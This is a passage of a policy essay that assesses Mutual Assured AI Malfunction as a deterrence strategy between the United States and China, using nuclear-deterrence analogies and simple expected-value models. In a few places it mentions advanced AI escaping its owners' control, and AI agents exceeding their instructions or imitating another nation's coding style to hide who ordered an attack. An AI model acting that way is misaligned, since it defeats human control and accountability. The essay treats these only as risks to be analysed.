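A government may also lose by staying out of the race. If waiting has an expected loss of C, the threshold falls to (L − C) / (G + L). Suppose a government thinks that if it holds back, its rival has a one-in-five chance of winning, and that it would lose 50 if the rival won. C is then 10, and with G and L both at 50 the threshold drops from 50 to 40 percent. With L at 1, a 2 percent chance that the rival will win makes racing worthwhile at any odds.

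The fear of losing control makes racing less attractive. If a government thinks that a superintelligence it built would be equally likely to bring it a gain of 50 or a loss of 50, the average gain is zero and racing is never worthwhile. Leaders' beliefs about control could therefore restrain them more than any threat of sabotage.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared catastrophe won't stop a race that has already begun. A simple version of the argument, leaving out his treatment of timing, uses p for the chance that a superintelligence escapes control, D for the harm this does to each country, V for the winner's prize and F for what the follower gets. A country that goes first can expect (1 − p)V − pD. If it lets its rival go first, it can expect (1 − p)F − pD. The difference, (1 − p)(V − F), doesn't depend on D, so a worse catastrophe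 gives neither country a reason to hold back.

The result depends on each country expecting its rival to go ahead anyway. Tan contrasts his model with earlier work in which restraint is stable if countries make their choice before the race starts and fear the catastrophe more than they want the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead states to agree on a moratorium. A reliable way of stopping a rival would make D a deterrent again, because neither side would have to assume that the catastrophe would happen whatever it did. This may be the best argument for MAIM, but it works only if sabotage is reliable.

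### Recognising the forbidden act

Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack once the warheads land. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to treat an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research on their successors, as the equivalent of a nuclear attack. MIRI objects that AI will take over research gradually. A state could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. A model built to excel at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so developers can't easily improve only the harmless abilities. They also can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they may improve it after training by giving it better tools.

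*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the early stages of such a process may have begun, since AI agents that write code now play a crucial part in AI engineering.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. If a government misunderstands what its rivals will tolerate, small acts of sabotage can warn it before the conflict escalates.

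The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because everyone can see a blackout, even if nobody knows how large it would have to be to provoke retaliation. A recursion would happen inside a company's computers, so two governments could agree on what counts as one and still disagree about whether it had started.

A nuclear power retaliates after it is attacked, so its threat is easy to believe. Under MAIM, the threatening state must attack first, in peacetime, and its target is something most people regard as ordinary business. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war.

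Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that attitudes will change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do. They point out that many people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction ridiculous.

Attitudes may change, but there was little sign of that when Mazarr wrote. American officials thought they were ahead and could stay ahead. According to most reports, Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which using AI widely would matter as much as having the best model. A government that expects a gradual contest, with no decisive moment, has little reason to start a war to prevent one.

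The most credible threats under MAIM are spying and secret tampering, because intelligence agencies already do both, but these would also do the least damage.

### Seeing a project in time

The superpowers could count each other's silos from space, and hidden cheating would have taken years to matter. AI is much harder to measure. AI Frontiers argues that governments watch computing power, chips and data centres but may overlook better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways to learn from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with its R1 model, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models.

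Poor information can lead to two kinds of mistake. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and think it is trying to build superintelligence, which could start a needless conflict. Or they might miss a new model design that puts China far ahead, which could leave them no time to respond.

Even fairly good intelligence would often raise false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid, and an agency identifies 90 percent of the real bids but also raises the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of its alarms would be right (0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32). These figures are invented, but false alarms were also a problem in the Cold War. In Petrov's case, ground radar would have shown within minutes whether missiles were coming. Without inspectors, governments have no comparable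 check on a foreign data centre.

How long rivals would have to react depends on how fast a recursion would go. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take days or weeks, which would be too little time. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If it is faster than they expect, they think inspections could help states enforce earlier limits, which would leave more time to react.

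Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain those inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to an act that it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. A state could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI compares this to blackmail and expects states to resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states might accept inspection for their own safety, since the alternative is a race in which each side fears the worst. That could happen, but a shared interest in safety would then explain much of the cooperation that their theory attributes to threats.

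### Knowing who did it

A country that suffers a nuclear attack can usually tell where the missiles came from. Wildeford and Delaney think AI attacks would be much harder to attribute, because the AI might imitate another nation's communication patterns and coding style. They ask whom a government should punish after an attack by a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because developers who expect someone to ruin a dangerous project have reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur might be. This is a good answer as far as denial goes. But they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a rival can't understand the warning if it takes the damage for a software bug or blames the wrong country. Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the saboteur, but it also prevents the sabotage from serving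 as a warning.

Since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, an attack by a swarm of AI agents no longer seems far-fetched. In that case, people learned whose models the agents used. But if the target had been a Chinese laboratory, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American software and still not known whether the American government had ordered it, a company had been careless, or the agents had gone beyond their instructions.

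Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that is attacked has to establish what the attacker intended as well as who the attacker was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that after a secret cyberattack, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised, and so overestimate its chances.

A single intrusion doesn't show that investigators will usually fail. Agents leave records, and a company that keeps good ones might quickly show what its agents were doing and why. But a foreign government might not trust those records in a crisis.

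### Whether it is safe to wait

In one respect, MAIM is more stable in a crisis than the nuclear forces of the 1950s were. A state that sabotages its rival's AI project doesn't disarm the rival, whose hackers can strike back the next day. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects to lose if the other attacks first, but a state sabotaged first would normally lose time but could still respond.

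The greater pressure comes from the chance that sabotage will stop working if a state waits too long. A calculation that none of the critics makes shows how strong this pressure could be. Let q be the chance that a project is a real bid for dominance, H the harm if it succeeds, and S the harm to the saboteur from carrying out the attack. An attack now stops the project with probability a. If the state waits for clear evidence, an attack stops it with probability b. Attacking now has an expected cost of S + q(1 − a)H. Waiting has an expected cost of q × (S + (1 − b)H), because the state attacks only if the project proves dangerous. Waiting is better when

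a − b < (1 − q)S / (qH).

If H is 100 times S and q is 10 percent, the right-hand side is 0.09. A government that expected its chance of success to fall from 90 to 80 percent while it waited should then attack at once, even though there is a 90 percent chance that the project is harmless. If q is 30 percent, a fall of more than about 2 percentage points would be enough. By contrast, a country with submarines that nobody can find loses almost nothing by waiting.

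Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best work. Keeping AI projects exposed to sabotage, as MAIM recommends, should reduce these dangers. Critics can't fairly blame MAIM for fear that the race creates, but MAIM's defenders still have to show that sabotage would remain possible until very late in the race.

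Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up with the other's progress, and hide, spread out and protect its AI systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making the AI industry more resilient and for developing defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Both plans resemble Schelling's advice to protect retaliatory forces so that nobody has to act in haste.

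Protecting every AI project works well if superintelligence arrives through many small, uneven steps, as Mazarr expects, because no single project would then give its owner a decisive lead. If a sudden leap is possible, this would also protect the project that makes the leap. The choice between exposing AI projects and protecting them therefore depends on how quickly a lead can grow, which is still unknown. A state that wrongly chose protection might make its rival's project impossible to stop.

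### Who is in control

Nuclear deterrence assumes that governments weigh the consequences of their actions and control their own weapons. False alarms show that they have met these conditions imperfectly. But an advanced AI, unlike a warhead, might act against its owner's wishes, as Wildeford and Delaney point out.

Private companies also do most AI development. A government can decide not to race and still find that its companies have come close to a recursion, and its rivals may not believe that it had no part in this. MIRI suggests that governments may hesitate to restrain their companies for fear of losing their own chance of winning. Sagan's criticism of military organizations would apply here too, since a company can pursue its own goals and leave its country exposed to attack.

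The table compares nuclear and AI deterrence on the eight conditions. In the nuclear column, "met" refers to the United States and the Soviet Union after the 1960s, subject to the doubts discussed earlier about Soviet forces in the 1980s.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM in 2026 | What might improve MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The means to respond survive the forbidden act | Met by silos and submarines | Present before superintelligence, perhaps absent afterwards | Limits that apply long before superintelligence |
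| The response reaches its target and works | Met, since a few warheads are enough | Doubtful, since sabotage may only delay and must stop every project | Large, visible data centres and control of chips |
| The harm outweighs the gain | Met by a wide margin | Not met if a state loses only its project | A smaller prize, or harsher threats that risk war |
| Each side knows what the other can do and who has acted | Mostly met | Origin uncertain, intent more so | Shared records and incident reports |
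| The forbidden act is clear and the threat believable | Clear for a nuclear attack on the homeland, less so for attacks on allies | Act gradual and hidden, strong threats hard to believe | Limits that outsiders can measure |
| Neither side gains by moving first | Mostly met, under strain as missiles became more accurate | Sabotage doesn't disarm the rival, but waiting may be dangerous | Inspections and more time to respond |
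| Governments weigh consequences and control their weapons | Imperfectly met | Companies build the systems, and the systems may escape control | Government oversight of companies |
| Cheating or new technology can't suddenly upset the balance | Met for decades, less certain now | Not met if a hidden project or a new algorithm can give a decisive lead | Inspections that states can trust |

MAIM does worst on the size of the prize and the risk of a sudden change. A critic could still prefer it to an unrestrained race, because weak deterrence may be better than none. But the record of nuclear deterrence offers little support for MAIM, because most of the conditions that made nuclear threats effective are missing.

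### Would a reliable MAIM be international control?

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Most of the improvements in the table belong to the more stable forms and would require inspectors, agreed limits and a way to decide when somebody had broken them. The planners of 1946 wanted much of the same for atomic energy.

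MIRI proposes to draw the line much earlier than Hendrycks and colleagues do, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Inspectors would then check whether a large cluster of chips existed and would not have to judge how close its owner was to superintelligence. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report used similar reasoning in proposing that no government run a dangerous atomic plant. MIRI accepts that its proposal would delay some of the benefits of AI.

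Under a reliable MAIM, unlike under the Baruch Plan, states and companies would keep their own data centres, and each great power would enforce the limits with its own hackers. There would be no votes, so no state would have to give up a veto. MAIM comes closest to Fox's 1946 plan in this respect. It would still be an international control regime, since every member would accept common limits on a dangerous technology and let outsiders check its compliance. It would not be a world state, because its members would keep their armies and nuclear weapons.

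The problems that Dunn described in 1946 would then come back. States would have to accept the limits voluntarily, although each would fear that the others were cheating. They would have more time to respond than after an atomic attack, perhaps months. But a successful cheat could gain even more than it would have from a secret stock of bombs, so inspections would have to be nearly perfect. Dunn wanted honest states to keep bombs to punish a cheat, but if superintelligence can block retaliation, those states could not rely on any weapon after the cheat had succeeded.

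Tan expects verification to slow a race while AI is still developing, but to create new instability near the end, when one country may be tempted to break the agreement and finish alone. He suggests sharing the prize, which would reduce a country's gain from finishing first. In the earlier illustration, with a loss of 50, cutting the prize from 50 to 5 raises the threshold for racing from 50 percent to about 91 percent. But a country that had won could break its promise to share, and by then nobody might be able to enforce it. Sharing would be more credible if the other powers had some control over the system while it was being built, which would bring MAIM close to the joint laboratory that Hendrycks and colleagues passed over.

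Governments would also have to agree on who would admit inspectors first. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which was behind, had more to fear from inspectors. In AI the leading country may have more to lose, because, as AI Frontiers warns, the observation needed to judge a rival's progress could also be used to steal its secrets. Inspectors who only counted chips would learn less that was worth stealing but might miss an advance like DeepSeek's, and the leading country would have more reason to keep out inspectors who examined its models and research.
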